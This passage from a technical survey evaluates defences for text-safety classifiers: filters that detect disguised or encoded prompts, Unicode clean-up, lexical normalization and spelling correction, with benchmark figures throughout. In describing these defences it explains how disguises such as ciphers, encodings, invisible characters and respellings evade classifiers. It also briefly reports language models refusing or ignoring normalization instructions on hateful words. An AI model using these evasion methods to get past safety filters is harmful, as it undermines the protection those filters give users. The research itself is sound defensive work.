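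The test used 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, each disguised in five ways: reversed text, letter-number swaps, a letter-substitution cipher and two standard computer encodings. A threshold was chosen for each tokenizer to best separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
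| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Zychlinski and Kainan report no separate false-positive rate, but one can be estimated from their accuracy figures. Each comparison uses the same ordinary prompts and an equal number of disguised ones. Accuracy is the same for four very different disguises, so most of the errors are probably ordinary prompts that the filter flagged. For Qwen 3, an error rate of 0.4% across all prompts would then mean that the filter flagged 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The same calculation gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. Even the lowest estimate is eight times the rate for Anthropic's system in real traffic, though the two sets of messages are very different.

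The high accuracy also depends on the whole prompt being disguised. Suppose an English message has 120 characters and 25 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. If the writer respells one word so that it takes four tokens instead of one, the average falls only to 120 / 28 = 4.3, far above any of the thresholds. To find such words, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the filter to a sliding window of about five tokens. They illustrate this with one example and give no error rates. A phone number or an unusual surname could easily fall below the threshold in such a short window.

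### Why ordinary languages look disguised

All the ordinary prompts in that test were in English. In a language with high fertility, normal text can score as low as disguised English. *Defragmenting Language Models* reports how many tokens Qwen3's tokenizer needs for the same content in different languages, and finds that nearly all the languages it studied need 0.9 to 1.3 times as many characters as English. These figures can be used to roughly predict the score for any language. Suppose an English text has 480 characters and 100 tokens. The table shows the predicted scores for its translations at both ends of that range, to compare with the Qwen3 threshold of 2.69.

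| Language | Tokens | Characters per token, shortest text (432 characters) | Characters per token, longest text (624 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 143 | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| Hungarian | 213 | 2.03 | 2.93 |
| Māori | 233 | 1.85 | 2.68 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 241 | 1.79 | 2.59 |
| Hindi | 446 | 0.97 | 1.40 |

The filter would pass the Vietnamese text but flag the Māori, Gaelic and Hindi texts at either length. It would also flag the Hungarian text unless the translation was at least 19% longer than the English. The Gaelic text falls in the same range as the enciphered speech, so no single threshold could separate the two.

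Average text in some languages is only slightly above the filter's threshold. According to *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026), Gemma 3 uses 0.314 tokens per character in Croatian, or 3.18 characters per token. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.81, so a Croatian message with about 13% more tokens than average for its length would trigger the filter. A few typos or dropped diacritics could add that many tokens.

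Zychlinski and Kainan noticed the problem with Chinese and Arabic, where the filter became much worse at separating ordinary from disguised text. Their solution uses GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often splits a single character in these scripts into several meaningless fragments. Each fragment counts as at least one character when decoded separately, so the lengths add up to more than the original text:

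Σ length(decode(*t*)) / length(*x*) > 1

For example, the Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters but becomes six tokens, which gives a ratio of at least 2, compared with 1 for English. The system can therefore recognize Chinese or Arabic text and not apply the English threshold to it.

This leaves two gaps. Māori, Gaelic and romanized Hindi use Latin letters, so their ratio should be close to 1 and the filter would still apply the English threshold to them. Exempting Chinese and Arabic also means the system no longer checks for disguised text in those scripts, and Zychlinski and Kainan did not test such disguises. A separate threshold for each language would be fairer, but the system would first have to identify the language, which is difficult in short or code-mixed messages.

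### Perplexity filters

An older kind of filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold, measured over the whole text or in windows. This takes more compute than counting characters because a language model has to process every message.

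Zychlinski and Kainan calculated perplexity with three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones, likely in part because some disguised text is easy to predict. One of the encodings, for example, writes everything in zeros and ones. Combining perplexity with characters per token did clearly separate the two groups.

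Perplexity filters also miss harmful requests in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one at five thresholds on 3,000 fluent prompts, and it flagged none of them, including 346 that got past the assistant's safety training. The filter was built to detect garbled text, and these prompts contained none. The Chinese comment that reads as a remark about a sheltered building but sounds like an insult would probably pass for the same reason.

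The effect on other languages is hard to predict. A model trained on little Gaelic will assign low probability to Gaelic words, which raises perplexity. But when a tokenizer cuts a long word into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the average perplexity per token. An operator would therefore have to measure false positives on ordinary messages in each language. Either kind of filter is safest when it sends unusual text to a stronger classifier, because blocking the text would also block people whose languages the tokenizer handles badly.

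### Giving the classifier and the assistant the same text

If only the classifier receives cleaned text, it may approve a message that differs from the one the assistant answers. For example, if the clean-up deletes invisible characters that the assistant can interpret, the classifier judges only the visible words, while the assistant may act on the hidden characters too. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that developers make both tokenizers treat invisible characters and look-alikes the same way, log every character the clean-up removes, and raise an alert if the original contained invisible or control characters. Persian or Sinhala text would constantly trigger such an alert unless it made an exception for ordinary joiners.

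Passing the cleaned text to the assistant closes this gap, but the assistant loses everything the clean-up removed. A student who asks about 10⁵ gets an answer about 105. Someone who asks why two identical-looking passwords don't match can't get help if the clean-up has replaced the Cyrillic letter that caused the problem. An assistant that receives "martaba" for "mar7aba" may not recognize the greeting.

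A compromise is to give both models a lightly cleaned text *x*, with NFC applied and invisible characters removed wherever the language doesn't need them. The riskier rules, such as turning digits into letters, then produce a second copy *c*(*x*) for the classifier alone. The system flags the message if either version scores high enough:

max(*s*(*x*), *s*(*c*(*x*))) ≥ *τ*

The assistant receives only the original message, while the classifier checks both the original and the cleaned-up copy. At the same threshold, this system catches every harmful message that the classifier would catch by checking either version alone. But it runs the classifier twice, and it blocks every harmless message that the classifier flags in either version, including any flagged only because the clean-up garbled them.

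## Lexical normalization and how accurate it is

Lexical normalization replaces each non-standard word with its standard form, using knowledge of whole words and often of the sentence around them. It can turn "tmrw" into "tomorrow", whereas clean-up rules about single characters can only make simpler changes, such as shortening "stuuupid" to "stupid". Its accuracy varies widely by language. On the main current benchmark, one of the best systems cuts errors by about 80% in Vietnamese, but in Korean it introduces more errors than it corrects.

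### What counts as normalization

*MultiLexNorm* (van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines lexical normalization as "transforming an utterance into its standard form, word by word". A system may split a word or merge several, but it may not add or delete whole words.

| Change | As written | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "tmrw", "ppl" | "tomorrow", "people" |
| Split | "sucha", "Ima" | "such a", "I'm going to" |
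| Merge | "to morrow" | "tomorrow" |
| Leave alone | "hahaha", "@username", "wifey" | the same |

MultiLexNorm is a benchmark of 12 social media datasets, ten that each cover one language and two that mix languages. Most words need no change, though 37% of the Turkish words do, compared with 6.9% of the English ones. Dutch has the highest share of words that need to be split, at 6%, because people write "kga" for "ik ga" ("I go"). Words that need to be merged never exceed 2%.

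Annotators have to decide whether a nonstandard word is slang or a misspelling, and they don't always agree. *MoNoise* (van der Goot and van Noord, 2017) gives examples from two English datasets, one of which expands "lol" to "laughing out loud" while the other keeps it.

### Error reduction rate

Plain accuracy makes every system look good, because a program that changes nothing already gets most words right. MultiLexNorm therefore measures improvement over leaving the text as it is:

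error reduction rate = (system accuracy − leave-as-is accuracy) / (1 − leave-as-is accuracy)

Suppose 100 words in a 1,000-word text need correction. Leaving the text alone gives an accuracy of 0.900. A system that fixes 70 of the 100 but wrongly changes 15 correct words leaves 900 + 70 − 15 = 955 words correct, for an accuracy of 0.955. Its error reduction rate is (0.955 − 0.900) / (1 − 0.900) = 0.55, or 55%. A perfect system scores 100%, and one that introduces more errors than it fixes scores below zero.

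A system that fixes 55 words and spoils none also scores 55%. The two systems would affect a classifier differently, because only one alters words that were already correct. The measure also doesn't distinguish a wrong correction from no correction. If "stuipd" becomes "stupor", the score is the same as if the system had left it alone, but a classifier would receive a real word that the writer never meant.

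### From candidate lists to byte-level models

Han and Baldwin (2011), in *Lexical Normalisation of Short Text Messages*, normalized English tweets. Their method considered only words missing from a dictionary, so it could not correct "cant", which is also a word, to "can't".

1. **Generate candidates.** The program collected dictionary words within two character edits of the unknown word, or within one edit of its pronunciation. This found "earthquake" for "earthquick" but not "conversation" for "convo". The right word was in the list 88.8% of the time, among an average of 1,269 candidates.
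2. **Detect misspellings.** A classifier used the neighboring words to separate misspellings from names and new words. It caught 85.3% of the misspellings, but only 61.1% of the words it flagged were misspelled.
3. **Choose a replacement.** The program ranked candidates by similarity and context, which can show whether "hw" means "how" or "homework". Together with a slang dictionary, it chose correctly for 75.3% of misspelled words, provided that people had already marked which words those were.

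Replacements from the slang dictionary alone were correct 96.1% of the time, but they fixed fewer than half of the misspelled words.

Van der Goot and van Noord's MoNoise dropped the separate detection step. It adds the original word to the candidates, so keeping the word unchanged is ranked alongside every possible replacement. Given "most social pple r troublesome", a spelling checker suggests "Pol" for "pple". Word embeddings trained on 760 million tweets suggest "people", because the two spellings appear in similar contexts. A list of replacements from the training data supplies "are" for "r". Other modules complete shortened words and try splitting words. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then ranks the candidates. One of the most useful inputs to the ranking is how often each candidate occurs next to the neighboring words in tweets and in Wikipedia.

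Character-level translation treats informal spelling as the source language and standard spelling as the target, so it can produce words that aren't on any candidate list. Scherrer and Ljubešić used it in the 2021 MultiLexNorm competition. Their system first predicted whether each word needed no change, different capitalization or a rewrite, and then translated the words that needed rewriting character by character. It came second, with an average error reduction of 53.6%, ahead of MoNoise at 49.0%.

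Samuel and Straka (2021) won with a score of 67.3%, using a system they describe in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021*. The system uses ByT5, a language model that processes text as bytes instead of subword tokens. It marks the start and end of one word in the sentence, and the model outputs the standard form of that word only. It repeats this for every word, with the full sentence as context.

Because real training examples were scarce, Samuel and Straka made more by corrupting Wikipedia text. They estimated from the real data how often people make each change, so in English they replaced "people" with "ppl" 39.7% of the time and removed 46.8% of apostrophes. They trained a separate model for each dataset, first on the corrupted text and then on the real examples. Adding the corrupted text raised average error reduction from 59.2% to 64.9%, and more real data and a combination of four models raised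 it further. A similar model with subword tokens reached only 33.6% without the corrupted text.

Handling each word separately is slow. A single model processed at most 91 words per second on a 2020 graphics card, so a 20-word message would take roughly a quarter of a second.

### Where normalization stands now

*MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese to the benchmark and tested four large language models as normalizers. An encoder first picked out the words that seemed to need a change. A lookup list from the training data then supplied replacements for words with one clear standard form, and the language model handled the rest, using a prompt with eight solved examples.

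The table gives error reduction rates in percent. "Lookup" is a simple program that always uses the most frequent replacement in the training data. The 2021 column gives the scores of Samuel and Straka's winning entry, and the other scores are from Buaphet and colleagues.

| Dataset | Words needing change | Lookup | ByT5, 2021 | ByT5, retrained 2026 | GPT-4o system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 16.0% | 75.6 | – | 77.4 | 80.0 |
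| Slovenian | 15.6% | 56.7 | 80.1 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| English | 6.9% | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Indonesian | 47.5% | 58.9 | – | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Danish | 9.3% | 49.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| Indonesian-English | 12.2% | 61.2 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Serbian | 7.7% | 42.5 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Dutch | 28.3% | 37.6 | 63.6 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Croatian | 8.9% | 36.5 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 55.1 |
| German | 18.0% | 32.0 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 55.0 |
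| Turkish | 37.0% | 15.4 | 68.6 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Turkish-German | 24.1% | 21.8 | 68.6 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| Spanish | 7.7% | 25.6 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| Italian | 7.3% | 18.6 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| Thai | 4.7% | 41.9 | – | 6.9 | 44.0 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 5.8 | – | 39.2 | 22.5 |
| Korean | 7.5% | 6.4 | – | −2.4 | −8.7 |
| *Average* | | 38.3 | 67.3 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

Many of these differences would not be visible from accuracy alone. The GPT-4o system gets 97.7% of words right in Thai and 97.6% in English, but its error reduction is 44% in Thai and 69% in English.

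The tie between ByT5 and GPT-4o depends on how ByT5 was trained. Buaphet and colleagues retrained it without corrupted Wikipedia text because realistic corruptions are hard to design for the new languages. On the original 12 datasets, this version averages 60.2% and the GPT-4o system 58.6%. The corrupted text had added nearly six points in 2021, so a ByT5 trained with it would probably still be clearly ahead on those datasets. On the five new datasets, the GPT-4o system averages 41.2% and the retrained ByT5 37.8%.

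The best open model, Gemma 3, averaged 50.6%. Without the lookup list, GPT-4o fell to 49.1% and Gemma 3 to 41.9%. In German, however, GPT-4o did better without the list (64.5% against 55.0%), perhaps because the right replacement there depends more on context.

The language models' most common error was choosing the wrong replacement. Less often, they changed words that should have stayed or missed misspellings. They often missed misspellings because they refused to answer or ignored the instructions. Hateful words were among the causes of GPT-4o's errors in Korean. This is a serious weakness in a normalizer for a safety classifier, because those are the words the classifier most needs restored.

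All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested more recent models on modernizing the spelling of Early Modern English books. Most scored above 97% accuracy, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached 97.98%. Comparing these figures with the table would require knowing how many words were already in modern spelling. GLM-5.2's score would be an error reduction of 80% if 90% of the words were already modern, but only 33% if 97% were. Printed books also contain little of the slang and abbreviation found in chat messages.

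### One model for many languages

An operator with users in many countries might prefer one normalizer to a dozen. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, tested how well this works by training a small character-level model on random groups of one to twelve MultiLexNorm datasets. Averaged over ten of them, error reduction was 31.2% when each language had its own model, peaked at 31.6% with two languages, and fell steadily to 19.1% with all twelve, about 40% below the peak. The best number of languages varied:

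| Dataset | Trained alone | At its best | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 46.4% | 46.4% (alone) | 16.4% |
| English | 38.4% | 38.4% (alone) | 8.8% |
| Danish | 45.0% | 49.8% (2 languages) | 28.5% |
| Serbian | 25.9% | 32.9% (4 languages) | 25.2% |
| Turkish | 10.2% | 12.5% (6 languages) | 10.2% |
| Spanish | −84.7% | −38.7% (10 languages) | −45.1% |

Spanish and Italian, which Rahbar left out of the average, scored below zero at every group size. They improved with more partners, probably because their own training sets contain few corrections (about 550 in Spanish and 920 in Italian).

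Rahbar attributes the decline to languages competing for capacity in a model of fixed size, where "capacity" includes training time per language. Reduced training time could explain much of the decline. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words, which is enough for 58 passes through the English data alone but only 7 through all twelve datasets combined. When Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total amount of training data held constant, the drop grew to 52%. A steeper drop is expected in that setup because each added language leaves less data for the others.

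The model has 1.5 million parameters, compared with 300 million for the ByT5 system, and a larger model might handle more languages. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers*, Bucur, Cosma and Dinu (2021) got mixed results with mBART, a much larger translation model. A joint model did better than separate ones in German and Dutch but far worse in Croatian and Slovenian, where it just repeated the first word of the sentence.

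### What makes a language hard

How hard a language is to normalize probably depends more on how often the same misspellings recur than on how many words need changing. Systems do well on Indonesian, where nearly half the words need a change, and poorly on Japanese, where few do. In Vietnamese, the same informal spellings recur so often that the lookup program alone reaches 75.6%. It reaches only 15.4% in Turkish, where each word can take many different endings, so an exact misspelling is less likely to appear twice.

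Some scripts are particularly hard for ByT5. A Thai or Korean word takes more than nine bytes on average, about twice as many as an English word. When Buaphet and colleagues converted Thai characters to Latin letters before training, error reduction rose from 6.9% to 35.4%. The same approach raised error reduction for Korean only to 4.8% and did not help with Japanese. Other remaining errors involve foreign words written in the local script, small differences in tone marks, and words whose standard form depends on how polite the writer means to be.

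Part of the difficulty is that annotators don't always agree on the correct answer. In two English datasets, their agreement scores for whether a word needs changing range from 0.59 to 0.89 out of 1. When they agree that it does, they nearly always choose the same replacement (98.7% of the time in English and 96.3% in Danish). In Italian they did so only 74% to 78% of the time, partly because some didn't correct capital letters. A system can therefore lose points for a sensible correction. Bucur and colleagues' model changed Spanish "n puedo" to "no puedo" ("I can't"), which counted as an error because the annotators had left the "n". But disagreement can't explain the Korean results, because the Korean annotators had an agreement score of 0.92.

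Error reduction has no clear meaning where there is no agreed standard spelling, as in romanized Bangla. A benchmark could require Bangla script, one Latin spelling for each word, or any of several Latin spellings, and the same system would get a different score each time. Buaphet and colleagues treat conversion between scripts as a separate task, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well normalizers would handle romanized Bangla or Arabizi.

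Dialects raise a similar problem. The German dataset maps "isch", a spelling of a regional pronunciation, to standard "ich" ("I"). Dialect speakers may not regard such a spelling as wrong, and replacing it can remove social meaning. If a dialect has no written standard, annotators must either invent one or use the standard of a related language, which for some words amounts to translation.

### Effects on parsing and sentiment analysis

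The MultiLexNorm competition also tested whether normalization helps a parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words. The organizers trained parsers on standard text and ran them on seven collections of tweets in four languages. The share of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right type of link rose from 62.5% without normalization to 64.2% with the ByT5 system. On standard text, the parsers score about 79%. Normalization improved the labeling of parts of speech, such as noun or verb, by at most 1.5 percentage points.

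A better normalizer didn't help in proportion. The lookup program achieved half of ByT5's gain in parsing, although its error reduction was much lower (38.4% against 67.3%). Two of the English collections, which also have normalizations made by people, suggest why:

| English tweets | Words needing change | No normalization | Lookup | ByT5 | Normalized by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for non-standard spelling | 31.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
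| General | 1.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 60.4% |

ByT5 raised the parsing score by almost five points on text where nearly a third of the words needed changing. On text where almost none did, it made parsing slightly worse, probably by changing words it should have left alone. Even perfect normalization would have raised the score on that text by only 0.4 points. If most users write in fairly standard spelling, an operator who normalizes every message would mostly be processing text that needs almost no changes.

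Bucur and colleagues tested whether normalization improves emotion recognition in tweets about museums. The F1 score rose from 22.65 to 23.43, and the gain in a test on offensive language was similarly small. Their classifier counts words and treats every spelling as a different word, so it should benefit more from normalization than a transformer that can partly recover a respelled word by itself. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) notes that large language models handle non-standard text better than earlier models did, without normalization. The gains measured in 2021 may therefore be smaller with current models.

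## Spelling correction in front of a classifier

Normalization has improved parsers and tweet classifiers only slightly. In the offensive-language test by Bucur and colleagues, it raised F1 from 57.15 to 58.08. But most people who wrote those tweets were probably not trying to mislead a classifier. Misspellings chosen by an adversary can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more, and correcting them can restore far more.

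### The semi-character recognizer

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word recognizer in front of a classifier. The recognizer outputs a standard word for each word in the sentence, and the classifier receives only those outputs. Its "semi-character" design represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. For other misspellings, the recognizer uses the rest of the sentence to choose a word.

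The recognizer knew 10,000 words from movie reviews, so it needed a rule, called a backoff, for words outside that list. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- **Pass-through:** leave the word as it is.
- **Neutral:** replace it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background:** send it to another recognizer, which knows 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.

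They tested the recognizer with classifiers that label movie reviews positive or negative. The adversary could add, drop, replace or swap letters inside a word, but could not change the first or last letter, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters. For each review, a program tried each allowed change on its own until one made the classifier give the wrong label. In a sample of 50 altered reviews that had misled a classifier, 48 still conveyed the original sentiment to readers.

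| Classifier's input | Accuracy, clean text | One chosen change | One chosen change, neutral backoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 55.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 75.0% |

BERT was the best classifier on clean text, but a single change cut its accuracy by about half. The whole-word classifier lost less accuracy because it treats all unknown spellings as the same "unknown" word. BERT and the character classifier receive a different input for nearly every misspelling, which gives an adversary more inputs to choose from.

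### Why an accurate corrector can protect badly

The number of different inputs also matters when a corrector stands in front of the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues call this the corrector's sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (different outputs / misspelled versions tried)

If the corrector turns 100 misspelled versions of a sentence into 30 different sentences, its sensitivity for that sentence is 30%. Each of the 30 gives the adversary another chance to get a wrong label from the classifier. The table compares the three backoffs in front of BERT.

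| Backoff | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, clean text | One chosen change | Two chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral backoff made the most word errors but protected BERT best, though only slightly better than the background recognizer. The whole-word classifier's results are clearer evidence that a more accurate recognizer doesn't always give better protection. After one change chosen by the attacker, that classifier's accuracy was 58.6% with no corrector, 59.6% with the background recognizer, which was the most accurate of the three, and 63.2% with either of the others.

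Low sensitivity can come with lower accuracy on clean text. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral backoff lowered BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced correctly spelled names. Such replacements could do more damage in a safety system. If a slur is missing from the recognizer's vocabulary, the neutral backoff turns it into "a", and the classifier never receives the word that makes the message harmful.

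### Robust encodings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tested a corrector of this kind against an adversary who could misspell every word in a sentence. Its average accuracy on six language tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. Their own method gives up on recovering the exact word and instead limits how many inputs the typos can produce:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that share a possible typo.
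2. Group linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
3. Give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Replace anything that is not a typo of a known word with a "masked word" symbol.
4. Train and run the classifier on the codes alone.

In an example vocabulary, "at" and "aunt" form one cluster with the code "at", and "abet" has its own cluster. The typo "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with a letter missing, but its code is "at" either way. The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and it gets the code of the more frequent word, "at". The classifier therefore always receives "aunt" as "at", but it can receive "abet" as either "abet" or "at", depending on how it is spelled.

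Suppose that in the sentence "my aunt would abet it", the words "my", "would" and "it" each have only one reachable code. One typo per word can produce about 2.2 billion versions of this sentence, but only two code sequences, "my at would abet it" and "my at would at it". If the classifier labels both sequences correctly, it labels all 2.2 billion versions correctly. Because this check covers every allowed typo, it gives the exact accuracy against the worst one. A search for successful misspellings can miss some and so overestimate that accuracy.

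Larger clusters leave fewer sequences to check but merge more words that the classifier may need to tell apart. Jones and colleagues balance the two aims with a weight *γ*:

score = *γ* × fidelity + (1 − *γ*) × stability

Stability is high when a word's typos map to few codes, and fidelity is high when frequent words keep separate codes. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and merges clusters as long as the score improves.

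| System | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy against typos in any word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Corrector and BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Clusters for stability only, and BERT | 72.7% | exactly 70.0% |
| Balanced clusters and BERT | 76.1% | exactly 71.3% |

With balanced clusters, 66% of movie reviews had only one reachable code sequence. But the guarantee lowered accuracy on clean text by ten percentage points, which would be a large loss for a safety system whose users mostly spell normally.

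It also covers only one added, dropped, replaced or swapped letter per word, with the first and last letters fixed. That includes "stuipd" but not "stoopid", which needs two edits, "idi0t", which contains a digit, or "stu pid", which contains a space. The system would replace "idi0t" with the masked-word symbol, which removes the insult. Romanized and code-mixed messages aren't covered either.

A classifier that must give the same label to every typo within the bound cannot flag "you loser" and pass "you lover". None of the six tasks involved harmful text, where such pairs would matter most.

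### Correctors on human-written changes

*NoisyHate* tests four spelling correctors on toxic comments, each with one word altered to a spelling that people had used online. The table gives the percentage of altered words that each corrector restored.

| Corrector | Repeated letters ("stuppppid") | Missing letters ("stupd") | Special characters ("st*pid") | Mixed capitals ("sTuPId") | Capitals that spell a word ("democRATs") | All |
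|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 69.8 | 75.1 | 32.2 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 75.5 |
| pyspellchecker | 54.4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 72.8 |
| Bing spelling service | 40.6 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 63.3 |
| NeuSpell | 29.4 | 55.0 | 44.8 | 86.7 | 93.1 | 58.3 |

The high scores for capitals are weak evidence that the correctors work, because the researchers converted each output to lower case before comparing it with the original word. A tool that left "sTuPId" unchanged still scored as correct. The same step turned "DemocRATs" into "democrats", which counts as a success even though it removes the insult, as *NoisyHate* acknowledges.

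No tool did well on all three of the other types. The simple pyspellchecker, which looks for frequent words within a few edits, was by far the best with special characters. The researchers suggest that it benefited from always returning its best guess, while the other tools left a word unchanged when their confidence was low.

At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective service caught 81.4% of the comments in clean form and 67.2% in altered form. The study did not run Perspective on the corrected comments, so it can't show how much of the loss a corrector would recover. The tools date from 2022, and current language models would probably restore more.

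### Restoring disguised text messages

*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures detection, false alarms and delay together on 1,000 real Chinese text messages. The messages are split about evenly among fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless ones, and most of the harmful ones contain disguised words. All but one of the systems in the table use the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

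| System | Harmful passed as harmless | Harmless flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification | 20.4% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
| Direct, with 20,000 more disguised training examples | 14.5% | 6.4% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the text, then classify | 13.8% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| Restoration learned in training (ReCAST) | 10.3% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, direct | 5.9% | 2.4% | not reported |

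Restoring the text before classification reduced both misses and false positives, but it doubled the delay. More training examples reduced misses almost as much without the added delay. Restoration's clearest advantage over extra examples was therefore its lower false-positive rate, perhaps because the harmless messages also contained typos and variant characters. But that difference is based on few messages, since a rate of 2.8% is only 7 of 250 harmless messages, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

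The comparison may underestimate what a corrector can do, because the classifier was trained on unrestored text and might have done better if trained on restored messages. But the restoration model was trained on the kinds of disguise the team expected, and an adversary could invent others.

ReCAST learned during training to find and restore disguised words, but in use it outputs only a label, so it avoids the delay. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, did best with no corrector, but Huang and colleagues consider it too expensive to run on every message. A corrector may therefore help most when the classifier is too small to interpret the text itself.

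Even perfect restoration leaves the classifier to judge the message, a step at which the models tested by Wang and colleagues often failed.

### When the correction is wrong

Correctors have been much less reliable in front of models that answer questions. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested a spelling checker in front of Llama 3.1 on text with one letter changed in a tenth of the words. Across two benchmarks and two kinds of typo, the checker's effect ranged from 4 fewer correct answers per 100 to 3 more. When the model repaired the text itself, its score on one set of questions about short passages fell from 73 to 13, because it rewrote facts that the questions depended on.

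The researchers also built a corrector that looks for rare, surprising or heavily split words and replaces them with similar vocabulary words. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, and its false-repair rate was 22% to 25%. In eight tests on four models, it never significantly improved accuracy. Their explanation is that a misspelled fragment at least signals an error, while a fluent wrong word changes the meaning with no sign of one.

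A spelling corrector placed in front of a safety classifier can turn harmless text into harmful text. If its vocabulary contains "idiot" but not "idiom", it may turn "what a lovely idiom" into an insult. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in instructions to robots, where a corrector whose vocabulary lacks "pan" may change it to "pen". People who write about unusual subjects, or whose names resemble common words, are most exposed to these errors. Telling a model to leave names alone doesn't fully solve the problem. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* reports that a model modernized the spelling of a proper name despite being explicitly told to preserve names.

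Normalizing spelling can also destroy the strong social meaning that some nonstandard spellings carry, according to a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues that Bucur and colleagues cite. Bucur and colleagues' normalizer shortened the Spanish laughter "jajajajajaja" to "ja". Removing the laughter from a message that says "you idiot" deprives a classifier of a sign that the writer may be teasing a friend.

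Text that mixes languages causes further errors. Given a sentence from the German data that began "Why Germany says 'nein'", the same normalizer translated the English words into German. Correcting a dialect spelling such as "da" to "the" might keep the spelling from affecting a classifier's output, but a corrector may also replace a dialect word it doesn't recognize with an unrelated standard one.

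### Classifying both versions

As with Unicode clean-up, an operator can limit this damage by scoring both the original and the corrected text. The result then depends on how the system combines the two scores, as these invented examples show.

| Message | Original score | Corrected score | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult "idi0t", corrected to "idiot" | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
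| Harmless "idiom", wrongly changed to "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Insult "democRATs", changed to "democrats" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a system that uses only the corrected text gets the first message right and the other two wrong. Using the higher score catches both insults but also blocks the harmless "idiom". Averaging the two scores passes "idiom" but misses "democRATs".

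Using the higher score, which flags a message when either version reaches the threshold, makes evasion harder, because an adversary must find a spelling that scores low both before and after correction. To see what this costs in false positives, suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that the two versions of each message lead to these decisions:

| Flag the message when | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
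|---|---|---|---|
| the original scores high | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| the corrected text scores high | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| either scores high | 85 | 160 | 35% |
| both score high | 65 | 60 | 52% |

The "either" rule catches 5 more harmful messages than using the corrected text alone, but it also blocks 40 more harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct can be even lower in real systems. *SITO* (2026), which tested a commercial text-safety service, estimates that if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in three of the service's categories.

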